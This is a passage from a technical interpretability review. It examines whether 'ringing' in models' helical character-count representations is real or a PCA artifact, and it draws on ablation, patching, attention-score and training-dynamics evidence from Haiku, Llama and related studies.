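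The decoder vectors are better evidence than the curves rebuilt from them. If a small dictionary caused the ringing in these vectors by forcing the code into too few features, a larger one should have weakened it, but Gurnee and colleagues found ringing at all three dictionary sizes they compared.

### Removing and replacing the count

The tests so far examine vectors without changing them. In an ablation, researchers delete part of a vector and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the count averages from the residual stream at one early layer of Haiku. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

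They then replaced the count instead of deleting it, a method called patching. In the prompt that ends with 42 characters on the line and "aluminum" as the next word, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count c. They did this at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, keeping the counts at those tokens six characters apart. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector changed whether the model broke the line.

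Other features could share these six dimensions, in which case deleting them would damage more than the count. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves little room for sharing. Deleting the dimensions mostly affects newlines, which supports their view.

Todd and colleagues repeated the ablation in Llama and measured how many characters separated the predicted line break from the correct one. At a width of 150, deleting three components raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting random directions had no effect. Setting the three components to their average value did nearly as much damage as setting them to zero, so the damage comes from losing the count rather than from giving later layers an unusual vector.

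They also found that the three fitted directions that display the helix allow a linear readout of the count, but deleting them had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. A probe can therefore find information in directions that later layers barely use, and a PCA plot of those directions would look as convincing as a plot of directions the model relies on.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar intervention to answer the objection that PCA creates phantom oscillations. The researchers trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed a helix. To test whether the principal components mattered, they kept only the first few, set the rest to zero and ran the remainder of the network. A relatively small number of components recovered most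 of the accuracy.

This result shows that the components carry useful information, but phantom waves can also carry it, because the leading components of any smooth ordered code preserve the approximate order of its values, whether or not the network uses a rotation. Kitouni and colleagues' other argument is stronger. Their network also separated even numbers from odd ones, whereas phantom oscillations have one frequency per component, with slower waves explaining more variance. Smoothness can't produce a pattern that alternates at every step, and this pattern matches the known tendency of protons and neutrons to pair up.

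They also changed the shape of the helix directly. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant, and increasing its radius sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. The helix appeared only when the training task included binding energy. Character counts have no equivalent of the even–odd pattern, because Haiku's components are the slow, smooth waves that PCA would produce anyway, so interventions on the curve's shape would be especially useful for character counts.

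The ablation and patching experiments in Haiku show that the model uses the subspace, but they don't test whether the sidelobes matter. Ablation removes the central peak and the sidelobes together. Patching replaces one point on the curve with another, and both points have sidelobes. A model that used a six-dimensional code without ringing could give the same results in both experiments.

Todd and colleagues came closer to testing the shape. They added a small set of weights to the first six layers of Llama and trained them to move the count averages towards a chosen curve, without training on the model's predictions. They averaged the error over widths up to 300.

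| Target for the averages at layer 5 | Error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Circle without the climb | 8.2 |
| Helix | 7.3 |

The helix did best, but a straight line, which has no sidelobes, had an error within about one character of the helix's. Most of the improvement seems to come from representing the count more precisely, with the choice of curve adding a little. Training also changed more than the target, since copying just the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. The same method would suit the tapered-code comparison proposed earlier.

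### Ringing in attention scores

The most direct functional evidence comes from the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. The model itself computes and uses these heads' attention scores. The heads' learned matrices determine the directions, so a researcher's PCA can't cause ringing in the scores.

Gurnee and colleagues trained one set of probes for the character count and a second set of 150 for line width. In Haiku's residual stream, the two sets are only loosely aligned, with a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.25. After multiplication by one head's query and key matrices, the maximum is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no structure. The inner products in the heads that compare count with width also ring, although the softmax largely suppresses the ringing.

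This evidence still depends on probes, which can ring more than the vectors they read. Using the actual queries and keys from running text would remove that doubt. Dunefsky and colleagues did so in Llama-3.1-70B, but they centred both sets of vectors first. To see what centring changes, write q̄ and k̄ for the means, q′ and k′ for the centred vectors, and expand the score:

q · k = q′ · k′ + q̄ · k′ + q · k̄.

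The last term is the same for all the keys being compared, so it cancels in the softmax, and subtracting the mean key does not change the attention weights. But subtracting the mean query removes q̄ · k′, which can favour some lengths at every position. Attention depends on the sum of the first two terms, and Dunefsky and colleagues plotted only the cosine version of the first. Plotting the sum of both terms, without scaling the vectors to length one, would show whether the rise at large differences exists in the scores that determine attention.

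If the rings survive the softmax, the heads' attention to the previous newline should rise near the end of the line, as expected, and again much farther from the end. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters remaining, but only for distances below 40. For six equally weighted waves on a circle of 150 counts, with no constant term, the first trough is at about lag 31 and the next peak at about lag 54, so a positive ring would lie beyond the range they probed. A simple extension would be to measure attention on wide lines at distances of 50 to 100 characters.

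Dunefsky and colleagues measured the output of the attention heads they studied over whole sentences when the model had to write a given number of words. The combined output rose smoothly towards the target length, with no sign of a second peak early in the sentence. However, the model was counting words in this task, not characters.

Ringing in a model could also affect its prediction errors, since a strong positive ring could make the model break lines much too early, at a characteristic distance. Todd and colleagues found that the original Llama model sometimes breaks a line 40 to more than 100 characters too early, but they describe a long tail of errors rather than a separate peak. The average error is also largest when the model has seen only one to three finished lines, so uncertainty about the line width is a simpler explanation.

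The softmax suppresses ringing in the scores, so ringing can be present in a real step of the computation and still have almost no influence on the output. We therefore can't infer from the scores alone that ringing affects the output much. The suppression also explains how a model could work despite ringing, and hence why training might not remove it.

### Following the code through training

Another control is to compare a model with earlier versions of itself. The researcher applies the same averaging and PCA to every version, so a change between them is more likely to reflect the model. Chaudhari did this in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, using a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text.

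The model learned the task abruptly, as an ordered curve for the character count emerged. Early in training, ablating the count subspace had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and suppressed the prediction of line breaks. PCA can also find waves in a code the model doesn't use, so the growing effect of the ablation is better evidence than the curve alone that the model had begun to use the subspace.

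Chaudhari found low-rank changes in the attention weights during the transition, along with a temporary direction in which the loss curved downwards. These are typical signs of a network leaving a saddle point, where progress had nearly stopped. Starting training with smaller weights delayed the transition.

The study also suggests a test for truncation. If training builds the curve from the slowest wave up, the curve should at first have too few waves to ring. On a circle, this lasts until the second pair of waves appears. Ablation should therefore start to affect predictions when the first waves appear, and sidelobes should appear only later. As training adds more waves, the rings should increase in number and move closer to the diagonal. If full-strength rings were present from the start, before the count affected any predictions, they would be more likely to come from the analysis than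 from the code.

With a fixed line width, the averages in such a study can't mix different widths, though they may in Haiku. But the number of characters remaining is then always the fixed width minus the count, so the two quantities trace the same curve in opposite directions. The model could learn a single boundary without comparing a count with a width. Repeating the experiment with several widths would show whether sidelobes in the count code appear before the comparing heads form, or only once those heads need a code that a linear map can shift.
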